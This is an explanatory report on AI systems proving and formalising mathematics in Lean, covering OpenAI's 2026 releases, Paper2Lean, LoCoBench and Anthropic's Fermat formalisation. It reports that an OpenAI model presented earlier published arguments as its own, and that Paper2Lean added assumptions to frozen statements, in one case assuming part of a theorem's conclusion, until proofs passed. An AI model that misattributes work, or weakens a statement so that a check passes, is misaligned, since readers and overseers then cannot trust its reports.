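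Paper 194 in the release gives a proof of Lech's conjecture in full generality, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a smaller result. Buzzard calls the formalization an impressive achievement. A reader told only that the paper "has been checked in Lean" would think that the kernel had confirmed the 66-year-old conjecture. Anything in the full proof that the corollary does not cover still depends on human reading.

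theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, believes the same is true of a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which proposes that one can describe spaces completely by a certain kind of algebra.

#### Does the code compile?

Someone then has to run the code. A file of a few hundred lines takes minutes on a laptop, but large AI-written projects can need a much more powerful machine. Buzzard had to borrow one with 96 processor cores to compile Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because an AI-written program could in theory delete files. Code that compiles may still contain `sorry` or additional axioms, so a checker would also want the list from `#print axioms`.

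#### How many papers have Lean code?

Published counts of the formalised results vary because they measure different things. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, gives a figure from OpenAI.

| Count | What it covers | Share of the release |
|---|---|---|
| about 325 | papers with some Lean code, according to Xena | 45% of 722 papers |
| 300 | "top-line results" that OpenAI had formalised, according to Signal Desk | 42% of 719 papers |
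| 290 | theorems with Lean code, according to Xena | – |
| about 252 | those of the 290 whose code states the paper's main theorem | – |

The total of 719 excludes the three withdrawn papers. The 290 are theorems, not papers. Because the release has almost twice as many papers as problems, a single formal theorem can probably accompany more than one paper, which would explain how 290 theorems go with about 325 papers. At the same ratio, the 252 theorems with matching code would correspond to about 280 papers, which is close to OpenAI's 300. On any of these counts, most of the papers in the release have only a prose proof.

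### The ten results of August and their sources

It is hard to say where the model's ideas in the October papers came from. A smaller release two months earlier is more informative, because specialists recognised their own work in it.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results by an internal version of the model Astra, including disproofs of long-standing conjectures and solutions to three Erdős problems. People and the model prepared the manuscripts together, and the model then formalised every argument in Lean.

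Reports of the cost differ. Willison (2026) wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI had spent under $2,000 on each result. OpenAI's own page gives roughly $2,000 as the total for finding the solutions to "these problems", or about $200 each. This excludes whatever the company spent on problems that the model did not solve. In *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), Calegari passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten solutions, which would mean a success rate of about 2%.

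#### Sphere packing

In one of the ten results, the model lowered the best known upper limit on how much of a high-dimensional space equal balls can fill without overlapping. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, told Scientific American that the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. He called this research misconduct (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*).

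#### A non-sofic group

Another result answers a decades-old question in group theory, whether every group is sofic. OpenAI's paper constructs one that is not. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a ball. One can approximate a group by assigning each element a way of shuffling a large deck of cards. The shuffle for a combination of two elements should move almost all the cards to the same places as doing the two elements' shuffles one after the other, and the shuffles for different elements should put almost all the cards in different places. A group is sofic if one can do this as accurately as one likes for any finite selection of its elements.

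Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first, then studied the proof with colleagues as if a human had written it. They found that the key step combines ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

OpenAI originally announced that no progress had been made on the main result of the ten problems for at least a decade, and later changed this wording. Fournier-Facio blames the company's publicity, not its mathematicians, who had tried to credit these ideas in the paper. OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians, and promised small updates to the paper.

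#### What Lean does not record

OpenAI had formalised all ten proofs, and neither dispute is about whether they are correct. A Lean file can certify that an argument works, but it can't detect whether the argument came from somebody else's paper. The two cases therefore need checking by specialists who can recognise familiar ideas.

These complaints are strong evidence against ByteDance's diagnosis that provers cannot use the literature. ByteDance had written that significant progress usually combines insights from many related papers, which fairly describes what Astra did with the work from 2016 and 2019. The problem was attribution. Feng and colleagues had already warned that models may reproduce a proof from training without naming its source, and this may have happened with Miller's argument. A system that had found the 2016 paper by searching would at least have had a reference to cite.

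The October papers have the same weakness. OpenAI promised to improve the citations in future releases. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) are rewriting the existing papers in *oai-math-revised*, a project open to anyone from students to professors, because the originals can be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. Incomplete citations make the proofs harder to check, since a reader must know which theorem the author meant before checking whether it applies.

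#### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof is about news of other people's work rather than earlier papers. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises the account of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. By his account, he and Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year, with much help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster asked when OpenAI had started and eventually learned that the company had sent its first prompt only after hearing about their work.

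OpenAI's account partly matches this one. The company says that on 1 September it heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions each with a million-dollar prize. It then set its agents to work on all the open ones, and they proved the Navier–Stokes result about 88 hours after the first agents started. Formalising the proof took another 17 hours.

Buckmaster also asked whether the model had trained on the drafts the two had typed into Codex. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training. Nothing published shows that the model had seen the drafts. Even the rumour was useful, because it indicated that a problem unsolved for 90 years was now within reach. That helped OpenAI decide where to use its computing power, but this kind of help would not appear in a list of references.

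### A proof with a mathematician as guide

The October papers came mostly from single prompts, whereas the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a collaboration. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Calegari reads the proof's announcement partly as a record of the interaction between a human and a machine, and writes that Alpöge has been adept, perhaps more than any other individual, at getting new theorems out of AI. Calegari suspects that this reflects both skill and access to better models and more computing power, but does not know how much each contributes.

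An expert guide can supply what ByteDance thought provers lacked, by naming the relevant papers, rejecting a plan that misuses one of them and noticing when an idea has already been published. Success with an expert's help is therefore weaker evidence about what a model can do with the literature alone, but such help may be a more reliable way to get results that other people can build on.

### The 2025 diagnosis after the October release

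ByteDance wrote in December 2025 that provers could not contribute at a level comparable to human experts, because research depends on earlier papers. Ten months later OpenAI posted full solutions to more than 200 open problems, and nearly every paper in the release came from a single prompt. The release also included the theorem on the zeros of the zeta function, which OpenAI produced outside its standard procedure. ByteDance's claim is out of date as a description of what AI can do.

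It is less clear which part of the explanation was wrong. The August results indicate that models can use fairly recent specialist papers, and the Hilbert proof uses two long, technical theorems. So the best models can now generally build on earlier results in prose, which ByteDance listed as an unsolved task. OpenAI has not said whether its model could search, so it is not yet known whether models need to search for those results.

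ByteDance expected formalising new results, and the papers they rely on, to be a step towards solving open conjectures. OpenAI's models instead proved the conjectures in prose first and formalised as many as they could afterwards. Formalisation has turned out to matter most as protection against errors that spread from one paper to the next. The three withdrawn papers lacked this protection, which the zeta paper has.

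The model reported no progress on about nine problems out of ten. The makers of AlphaProof Nexus examined a sample of their system's failed attempts, but OpenAI has published no comparable study of its roughly 3,600. Some of those problems may need a theorem from a paper that the model did not know, the kind of failure ByteDance described, while others may need a new idea.

At least one outside paper already builds on the release's zeta result. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, expects much more such work, and in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the papers' ideas, if and when they understand them. Anyone who cites the release's solution to Hilbert's tenth problem relies on three manuscripts, and will want to know whether somebody has read them or Lean has checked them.

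## Paper2Lean: formalising twenty papers after building their background

Most papers in OpenAI's October release have only a prose proof. The third task on ByteDance's list was to formalise papers at scale, along with the papers they build on. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (November 2026) report doing this for 20 published papers in mathematical optimisation, the study of methods for finding the lowest point of a function. Their system, also called Paper2Lean, reads the PDF of a paper and writes the paper's definitions, theorems and proofs as a Lean project. The team first had to build a library of the theory that the papers assume.

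### The background library

The 20 papers date from 1983 to 2024. They study methods that approach a minimum in steps, or that move towards it continuously, like a ball slowed by friction. Several of the main theorems establish weak convergence. Roughly, a sequence of points converges weakly if each coordinate converges. In a space with infinitely many coordinates, take the point one unit along the first axis, then the point one unit along the second axis, and so on. Each coordinate is 1 at one point in the sequence and 0 at all the others, so the sequence converges weakly to the origin, although every point is one unit away from it.

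Mathlib has only part of the theory that such papers use, and its notation sometimes differs from theirs. Bai and colleagues therefore began by formalising part of a textbook, Bauschke and Combettes's *Convex Analysis and Monotone Operator Theory in Hilbert Spaces*. They used M2F, a system for translating whole books into Lean (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). M2F first writes every statement in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and repairs the result until all the files compile together. It then keeps the statements fixed and fills in the proofs. It keeps an edit only if the edit reduces the number of errors, or reduces the number of gaps without adding errors. In about three weeks, M2F turned 479 pages, most of them from textbooks, into 153,853 lines of Lean. Its proving stage also solved 96% of the FATE-H benchmark, compared with 80% for Seed-Prover 1.5.

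Bai and colleagues added results from earlier Lean projects on optimisation. The finished library, Foundation, has 61 files, 48,005 lines and about 1,257 definitions and theorems. It leaves out the 20 papers' own algorithms and main results. On average, a paper's formalisation imports eight Foundation files. Fourteen papers use the file on weak convergence, and the 2009 paper that introduced the FISTA algorithm uses nothing from Foundation.

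Foundation has about three lines of Lean for every seven in the papers. The researchers also did the first of ByteDance's tasks, finding the literature, themselves, since they knew which papers they wanted to formalise and which book covered the background.

### One paper's route through the system

One of the 20, an eight-page 2003 paper by Moudafi and Oliny, gives a method for solving A(x) + B(x) = 0, where A and B are operators that generalise functions that never decrease. Each step starts from the current point, adds momentum from the previous move, and solves an easier equation that uses A at the new point but B only at the current one.

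For example, let A(x) = x and B(x) = x − 2, with no momentum and a step size of 1/2. The new point x′ satisfies x′ − x + ½x′ + ½(x − 2) = 0, so x′ = (x + 2)/3. Starting from 4, the method produces 2, 4/3, 10/9 and so on, approaching the solution x = 1. The main theorem gives conditions under which the points converge weakly to a solution.

Paper2Lean handles such a paper as follows:

1. **Extraction.** A program converts the PDF to text. An agent reads all of it and lists the assumptions, definitions, algorithms, lemmas and theorems, 11 items in this case. If an assumption covers a whole section, the agent attaches it to every result there. It also adds definitions that the paper uses without stating them.
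2. **Dependency graph.** The system builds one from the items, rejects circular references and sorts the items into layers, so that everything an item needs lies in a layer above it.
3. **Statements.** One agent writes each statement in Lean, after searching Mathlib and Foundation for existing definitions. Another compares it with the source, and a third repairs any mismatch. The items in this paper needed an average of 1.55 rounds.
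4. **Freezing.** Once the checking agent accepts a statement, the system freezes it. Otherwise, a change to a lemma could break proofs that already use it.
5. **Proofs.** Agents work on all the items in a layer at once, and the next layer waits until every proof in the current one compiles. A final agent shortens the proofs.
6. **Merging.** After a batch of papers, an agent looks for definitions that several of them share. Moudafi and Oliny use an "ε-enlargement", a version of an operator that tolerates errors of size ε, and so does another paper in the set. A single definition in Foundation can serve both, and the condition ε ≥ 0 moves into the lemmas that need it.

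The eight pages became 2,015 lines of Lean, at a cost of 47.5 million tokens.

If the prover keeps failing and the planning agent identifies a missing assumption, the system may add it to the frozen statement. It added two to this paper's main theorem. The first is that a solution exists. This is necessary because if A is always 0 and B is always 1, there is no solution and the method keeps moving left, half a unit at a time. The second is that the distance between successive points shrinks to zero. Moudafi and Oliny's proof uses this condition "by hypothesis", although their theorem does not list it. Bai and colleagues accepted both additions because the published proof relies on them.

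### What the experts found

All 20 projects compile without any `sorry`. They contain 494 files and 110,910 lines of Lean, about 270 lines per page of the papers. Four optimisation experts with Lean experience compared the formal statements with the originals, two to each paper. They did this after the system had finished the proofs, because the proving stage can alter a statement.

They judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) faithful, but the counts for the individual papers add up to 473 of 497 (95.2%). Bai and colleagues corrected all the unfaithful items before releasing the collection.

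The results did not depend on one model. On three papers with 81 items in total, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each wrote 80 acceptable statements and proved all 81, although DeepSeek used 3.4 times as many tokens on the proofs.

#### A theorem that assumes too much

The appendix describes a case in which an added assumption was not acceptable. A 2023 paper by Adly and Attouch studies a point that slides down a landscape against dry friction of strength r. The point moves at a speed equal to the slope minus r where the slope is steeper than r, and stands still elsewhere. One theorem states that, for a convex (bowl-shaped) landscape, the speed never increases and falls to zero faster than 1/t, where t is time.

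Paper2Lean proved a version of Adly and Attouch's theorem with several extra assumptions, including that the speed tends to zero, which is a weaker form of the conclusion, and that a point that has stopped never starts again. Adly and Attouch derive both facts in their proof. The Lean theorem is true, but anyone applying it must first prove much of what the original theorem would have given them. The repaired version drops these assumptions.

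In both papers the system strengthened the assumptions until it could finish a proof. For Moudafi and Oliny this recovered something the paper had left out, while for Adly and Attouch it skipped part of the argument. Lean accepts the proof in either case, so somebody has to read the whole source to tell which happened.

The checking agent accepted another unfaithful item. In the original remark, a trajectory converges in the ordinary sense if the function being minimised has a certain property. The Lean version leaves out the trajectory and assumes the same property it concludes. Its proof is therefore `id`, the function that returns its input.

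#### When the source is wrong

Sometimes a translation cannot be both faithful and provable. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a tool that asks a paper's authors before substantially changing a main result. Its developers ran it on one of their own papers, about treatment effects in extreme events, and found that five of the seven results did not hold as printed.

One easily checked error is in the paper's formula for the average of (s/t)^α over all cases in which a random size s exceeds a large threshold t. Every such value is greater than 1 when α is positive, so the average must be too. The printed formula is α/(β − α), where β describes how quickly extreme sizes become rare. For α = 1 and β = 3, it gives 1/2, which is impossible. The correct formula, β/(β − α), gives 3/2.

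Fixing other errors required new assumptions or weaker conclusions, and the authors had to decide what they still wanted to claim. Paper2Lean does not include this step because its 20 papers are other people's published work.

### How translation errors add up

A rate of 95.7% sounds high, but a theorem may rest on many items. Suppose that each item is faithful with probability 0.957, independently of the others. The chance that 20 items are all faithful is

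0.957²⁰ ≈ 0.42.

Under the same assumption, the shortest paper, with 8 items, has a 0.957⁸ ≈ 70% chance of being free of errors, and the longest, with 42, has about a 16% chance. Adding up the chances for all 20 papers gives about 7 without errors, but the experts found 13. If errors were independent, a count that high would occur less than 1% of the time.

The errors are clustered, with four papers containing 21 of the 24 unfaithful items. In one of those papers, a quarter of the items are unfaithful. A reader can therefore trust a typical paper more than if errors were independent, but should be suspicious of everything in a paper after finding one mistake.

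Dependencies are a likely reason. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent that left out a condition at the very end of a long textbook definition. Conditions of this kind stop a proof from assuming that one particular number is even and concluding that all numbers are. Later agents worked around the faulty definition instead of correcting it, and so produced more unfaithful statements. The errors that PaperFormalizer found in the treatment-effects paper also spread. Three of the five faulty results inherited a mistake from one proposition, although their proofs also had errors of their own.

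Not every error spreads. Only the definitions in a theorem's statement affect its meaning, so the final theorem can be faithful even if a lemma used to prove it is mistranslated. An extra assumption in a lemma causes trouble when it can't be proved where the lemma is used, because the later theorem then has to assume it too. A lemma that is too narrow may also be useless in later proofs. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes a result about real and complex vector spaces whose Lean version covers only complex ones. The 42% is therefore the chance that all 20 translations are right, and the chance that the final theorem means what it should is higher.

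### The same papers in prose and in Lean

Bai and colleagues did not run Paper2Lean without Foundation, so their results do not show how much the library helped. A controlled test from another field gives some idea. In *GenLimitLib*, Li and Zhang (2026) built a Lean library for 30 papers on "language generation in the limit", a theory of how a program can learn to produce new valid sentences of an unknown language from examples alone. The library has 124,275 lines and fully covers 217 of the 405 claims they listed. Of the 106 claims it does not cover at all, 63 were outside the project's scope and 14 were inconsistent or false as stated.

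The test used five new, unpublished theorems related to five of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each theorem 20 times under each of two conditions, with 90 minutes per attempt. It always had the text of the five papers and the theorem's formal statement. In one condition it also had a few basic definitions in Lean, and in the other it had the library's 161 files for these papers.

| Theorem | Papers and basic definitions | Papers and Lean library |
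|---|---|---|
| A | 13 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| B | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| C | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| D | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| E | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Total | 48 of 100 | 79 of 100 |

Theorems D and E account for most of the difference. In the successful proofs of D, about 92% of the relevant code came from the library. Giving the model only the files that a known proof needed raised the total slightly, to 81, so finding the right file was a small part of the difficulty.

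Half the attempts also included a complete prose proof, which barely helped. Without the library, the model succeeded in 25 of 50 attempts with a prose proof and 23 of 50 without one. With the library, it succeeded in 39 with a prose proof and 40 without.

This is the best evidence so far that ByteDance's third task is a separate obstacle. For theorem D, the model had the papers, and in half the attempts it also had the proof, but it could not turn them into Lean in the time allowed. It succeeded every time when somebody had already done that work. However, the test is small, and a language model with access to the library proposed the theorems, so the selection may have favoured theorems that the library helps with.

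### AIProver and LoCoBench

AIProver, which Jana and colleagues presented in October 2026, combines an openly available language model with a harness, the program that controls the model's input, its tools and when it stops. It does not start from a library for a particular set of papers. Training alternates between two steps. A coding agent rewrites the harness and keeps versions that work better, then reinforcement learning trains the model inside the new harness.

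AIProver's rewards are graded, unlike Seed-Prover 1.5's all-or-nothing reward, and they also depend on whether the formal theorem is the right one. A complete proof of an unrelated theorem earns 0.30, while an unfinished proof of the right theorem earns 0.50.

Jana and colleagues test it on LoCoBench, whose 771 test problems have no public Lean version that a model could copy. Seventy-one come from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic. The other 700 come from the Mizar Mathematical Library, a large collection of proofs in a different formal language. A language model rewrote these as ordinary mathematical text. The median statement is 283 words long, and the median proof is 708.

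A system must produce both the Lean theorem and its proof, and it succeeds if any of four attempts passes. Lean checks the proof, then two language models compare the formal theorem with the prose and, for the Mizar problems, with the original formal version. All their verdicts must be favourable.

| Tools added | Claude Code with Opus 5 | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 34.1% |
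| OpenGauss | 54.3% | 41.9% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 72.5% | 44.5% |
| AIProver | 79.8% | 62.4% |

AIProver scored 36.7% on its own. As an assistant, it writes the Lean code and searches for proofs, while the coding agent plans, judges the statements and breaks up hard problems.

Only part of the rise from 41.9% to 79.8% is specific to AIProver. The coding agents without added tools had no connection to Lean's checker and no copy of Mathlib set up for them. Numina-Lean-Agent also provides both, and it raised Claude Code to 72.5%. With Claude Code, AIProver therefore scored 7.3 percentage points higher than Numina-Lean-Agent and cost less per attempt ($1.55 against $2.03). With Codex, it scored 17.9 points higher.

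With AIProver, Claude Code produced at least one compiling file for every problem. It failed on 20.2% of the problems because the judges rejected the theorem, which is the kind of error that Bai and colleagues' experts were looking for.

LoCoBench is easier than a real paper in one respect, because each problem is self-contained and the model that wrote the text had access to every hypothesis in the formal proof. Readers of Moudafi and Oliny, by contrast, have to notice a condition that appears only in the middle of a proof.

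### Fields with less preparation

The twenty papers were well suited to Paper2Lean's approach. They belong to a small area of optimisation, one textbook covers much of their background, and the team had formalised work in the area before. The team also built Foundation with these papers in mind. Other fields may have none of these advantages. For example, OpenAI's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem depends on theorems about modular forms whose proofs fill long research papers.

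Scores on LoCoBench also vary by field. Claude Code with AIProver solved 95.0% of the problems in algebra and 92.0% in number theory, but 70.7% in logic, set theory and computability. *MathAtlas* (2026) finds a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar concepts. The best model in its tests, gpt-oss-120b, correctly formalised 27.9% of the definitions already in Mathlib and 16.8% of those missing from it. The model is now old, and it had probably seen Mathlib in training.

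The closest comparison with Paper2Lean is *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026), which formalised papers in economics and computer science on subjects such as auctions, voting and recommender systems, and moved results that other papers might need into a shared library. Many of these papers use continuous probability, which is hard to handle in Lean. The 24 papers and their library came to 986,391 lines, about six times the size of Paper2Lean's 20 papers and Foundation together. Two papers took more than 100,000 lines each. At normal prices, the tokens for the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost roughly $16,000.

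Garg's totals are weaker evidence about faithfulness than the Paper2Lean audit, because language models did most of the checking and people reviewed only a few of the statements. Garg reports that errors are most common in translating statements.

Four of the 24 papers remain incomplete because background is missing. One needs more theory about random processes, and another needs a proof that a standard optimisation method converges. The other two need results from computational complexity, which Garg has assumed for now while other people build a Lean library for computer science.

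## Fermat's Last Theorem: formalising a proof with all its dependencies

In August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a far larger background than Garg's papers, and proved all the background results they used.

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a reviewer's question exposed a gap two months into the checking, and Wiles closed it after another year of work with his former student Richard Taylor. Wiles and Taylor's 1995 papers fill about 150 pages, but they cite many others. Buzzard (2026), in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, puts the full proof, with everything it depends on, at 2,000 to 3,000 pages.

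### The chain behind the 1995 proof

It is enough to prove the theorem for n = 4, which Fermat did himself, and for odd primes, since a 15th power, for example, is also a cube. So suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for an odd prime p. Gerhard Frey proposed studying the elliptic curve

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

The proof shows that this curve would have to be modular, and also that it cannot be.

Modularity links an elliptic curve to a modular form, which can be written as an infinite sum of powers of q with coefficients. For example, the curve y² + y = x³ − x² has four solutions modulo 2 and four modulo 3. Subtracting each count from its prime gives 2 − 4 = −2 and 3 − 4 = −1. The corresponding modular form is q multiplied by the factors (1 − qᵏ)²(1 − q¹¹ᵏ)² for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its expansion starts q − 2q² − q³, so the coefficients of q² and q³ are also −2 and −1. The match continues for every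 other prime, so the curve is modular. Each modular form has a whole number called its level, which is 11 here.

The argument about Frey's curve uses theorems by several people:

1. Barry Mazur's work from the 1970s implies that the points of order p on the curve form a single block. No smaller group of them stays together under the symmetries that permute the solutions of polynomial equations.
2. Theorems of Robert Langlands (1980) and Jerrold Tunnell (1981) supply a modular form whose coefficients match the curve's numbers modulo 3.
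3. Wiles and Taylor prove that some modular form then matches them exactly, so the curve is modular. If the curve behaves badly at the prime 3, Wiles uses a second curve to switch to the prime 5.
4. Kenneth Ribet's theorem (1990) replaces this form with one of lower level that still matches modulo p. It removes an odd prime from the level whenever that prime divides the curve's discriminant a multiple of p times. The discriminant of Frey's curve is (abc)²ᵖ/2⁸, so every odd prime goes and the level falls to 2.
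5. No modular form of the required kind has level 2, so the curve does not exist.

Each of these theorems has a long chain of its own. Buzzard writes that all known proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem need Mazur's theorem, whose proof is a 150-page paper from 1977. Mathlib could state the theorem in April 2026, but it lacked the theory of modular curves that the proof uses. Each point of a modular curve represents an elliptic curve with something marked on it, such as a point of order 19. To show that no elliptic curve has a point of order 19 with fractions as coordinates, one can send each supposed example to a point on

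y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15.

This curve has only three such points, (5, 9), (5, −10) and a point at infinity, so a question about infinitely many curves reduces to one about these three points.

Mathlib also lacked most of the theory behind Ribet's theorem and the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. The gaps included definitions as well as theorems.

### Buzzard's project

Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard has led a project to formalise the theorem, with a five-year grant of about £1 million from a British research council. When he wrote the proposal in 2023, formalising 2,000 pages looked possible but very slow, so he promised only to reduce the theorem to results from the 1980s. The *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, the project's detailed plan, allows contributors to assume any result published by 31 December 1989, including Mazur's theorem and one of Langlands's main theorems. In the invented network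 example, the equivalent would be proving the final colouring argument and leaving Grötzsch's theorem as `sorry`.

The project follows a more modern route than the 1995 proof. Taylor designed this route, which uses improvements that other mathematicians made in the following decades.

In 2025, Buzzard and his collaborators proved that a certain space of automorphic forms (a generalisation of modular forms) is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians knew this in the 1960s, so the plan allowed the team to assume it, but Buzzard wanted the definitions in Mathlib. In 2026 he turned to writing a precise list of 1980s theorems that together imply Fermat's Last Theorem. *Verification Overview*, an automatic count of the project's code, found 1,659 theorems with complete proofs and 29 with `sorry`. That ratio is a poor measure of how close the project was to finishing, since much of the hard work remained.

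In April 2026, Buzzard could not see a way to formalise the whole proof by 2029, even with AI. He argued that AI formalisation had succeeded on proofs, such as one about packing balls in 24 dimensions, whose objects were already in Mathlib or were easy to define. The objects in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem need careful planning. When Buzzard asked an AI system to define one of them, Hilbert modular forms, its first answer was wrong, its second was less wrong and its third was nearly right. He challenged AI developers to formalise Mazur's theorem and to define certain spaces that every known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs.

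### Anthropic's formalisation

Anthropic's agents finished a complete proof four months later. They followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's account of the 1995 proof, written for other mathematicians. According to Buzzard's Xena post *FLT* (2026), the argument works only for primes 17 and above. *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean* (2025), by Brasca, Birkbeck and colleagues, already covered the smaller odd primes, since every odd prime below 37 is regular.

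#### How the agents divided the work

Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from the group of Tianyi Peng, who works at Anthropic and Columbia University. As Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prove2Me*, the platform separates every statement from its proof:

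1. An agent posts a theorem in Lean with `sorry` in place of the proof, along with a description in ordinary language. Nobody can change the statement afterwards.
2. Any agent can then prove the theorem, disprove it, or prove it from other posted theorems that may themselves still lack proofs.
3. The platform compiles each proof using only the statements of the theorems it cites. A theorem counts as proved when all the theorems below it have proofs too.

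Dozens of Claude agents worked on Fermat's Last Theorem this way, using the shared dependency graph to choose what to prove next. The formal proofs of Ribet's theorem and the theorem of Wiles and Taylor remained incomplete until the last evening. Within seconds of an agent proving the last missing statement, both proofs were complete, as was the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Agents also wrote the intermediate statements, and other agents usually checked them before anyone started on a proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning that show some of the mistakes. On the last evening, an agent approved a lemma that relied on the claim that if r times F equals r times G, then F equals G. This fails for the maps in question for the same reason it fails on a clock, where doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock.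 Another agent objected, and the first one found its error on rechecking.

The excerpts also give some evidence of where the earlier results came from, since in several of them an agent reconstructs a published argument from memory, with question marks beside the page numbers. One agent, testing a step of Ribet's proof, first put a certain count at 1. A known formula assigns each object counted a fraction of the form 1/n, where n is a whole number, and these fractions must add up to 5/12. No single such fraction equals 5/12, so the count could not be 1. The agent settled on 2, which fits because 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12. Such recall can be wrong, but it cannot put a false theorem in the finished proof, because Lean checks every step.

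#### Length, time and cost

| Item | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Time | 11 days, 7–17 August 2026 |
| Theorems used in the final proof | 29,511 |
| Smaller lemmas inside the proof files | about 533,000 |
| Lines of Lean | about 13 million (10.5 million without generated boilerplate) |
| Output from the model | about 6 billion tokens |
| Cost in money | not published |

The code is more than five times as long as Mathlib. Anthropic used an internal model that it describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

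The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* multiplies the six billion tokens by the public price of Fable 5.1 and gets $300,000. This leaves out the text that the agents read, which can cost more than what they write. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) describes a smaller formalisation with Claude in which rereading stored text accounted for about $10,000 of the roughly $13,000 total at list prices. The Fermat run would therefore probably have cost well over $300,000 at public prices, although Anthropic pays less than those prices to run its own model.

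#### What people supplied

During the run, people wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. They also commented on priorities ("Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority") and offered encouragement. Anthropic says these people supplied no mathematics.

The agents started from a lot of human work. They used Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and from the proof for regular primes. The opening steps follow Buzzard's blueprint. The first, failed attempts contributed about 7% of the final code, not counting boilerplate.

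#### Checking the result

The platform checked each proof separately, so its "proved" mark did not rule out circular reasoning. If two theorems each relied on the other, both proofs could compile although neither theorem had a real proof. The team therefore recompiled everything outside the platform, confirmed that the dependency graph had no loops, and built the whole proof as one Lean project. Comparator and an independently written kernel called nanoda also accepted it.

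The proof uses no `sorry` and only the three standard axioms that Mathlib uses. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second allows a proof to pick an element from any non-empty collection, even without a rule for choosing it. The third makes related objects equal in a collection formed by treating them as the same. No result from Mazur, Langlands, Tunnell, Ribet or Wiles remains as an assumption.

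After compiling the code, Buzzard looked for signs of cheating. He asked an AI agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned, which only defined a convenient tactic.

A reader can check the final statement in a minute, including the condition that a, b and c are positive, which was missing from Buzzard's faulty version. None of the 29,511 intermediate theorems needs to match its published source, whereas every translated item in the twenty papers that Bai and colleagues formalised had to be faithful.

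Many of the intermediate theorems in the formal proof differ from the published ones. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare selected parts of the code with the original papers. Some formalised results cover only Frey's curves, and others use different definitions. The comparison did not establish any mathematical error in the papers or the code.

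### Can later work build on the code?

A formal proof is more useful if other people can reuse its parts. Ilin and Nugent studied reusability with a different theorem, Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a few months before the Fermat run. A space has a sequence of algebraic measurements called cohomology groups, and the theorem is that, for a large class of spaces, all the groups beyond the space's dimension are zero. Ilin and Nugent wrote the statement in Lean and gave Claude Code a textbook proof. After nine days of work, they had about 5,000 lines without `sorry`.

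One of the two, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then reviewed the code as a possible contribution to a library. The agents spent about two weeks responding, and the expert reviewed the code again.

The agents handled specific requests well. Several theorems assumed more than they needed, and the agents generalised them without trouble when asked. In other places, an agent had set out to prove x = y but proved only "if x = 0, then y = 0", because the rest of the proof needed nothing more. The agents fixed these too, even when it took a large rewrite. But they rarely found such weaknesses unless the reviewer pointed them out.

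Definitions were much worse. The agents had made 62, and the reviewer considered only one of them well done. Three kinds of mistake illustrate the problem:

- Some definitions were too narrow. The agents defined a type of object only for the algebraic structure in their own proof, though the idea applies to many others. Similarly, if somebody defines distance only for points in a plane, a later user who works in space can use neither the definition nor the theorems about it.
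- Others gave a new name to something Mathlib already had. Some of Lean's tactics work by matching the form of an expression, so Mathlib's theorems may no longer apply automatically to the renamed object.
- One definition meant only that n is smaller than the dimension of the space. Writing the inequality directly would have been shorter, and tactics would have recognised it.

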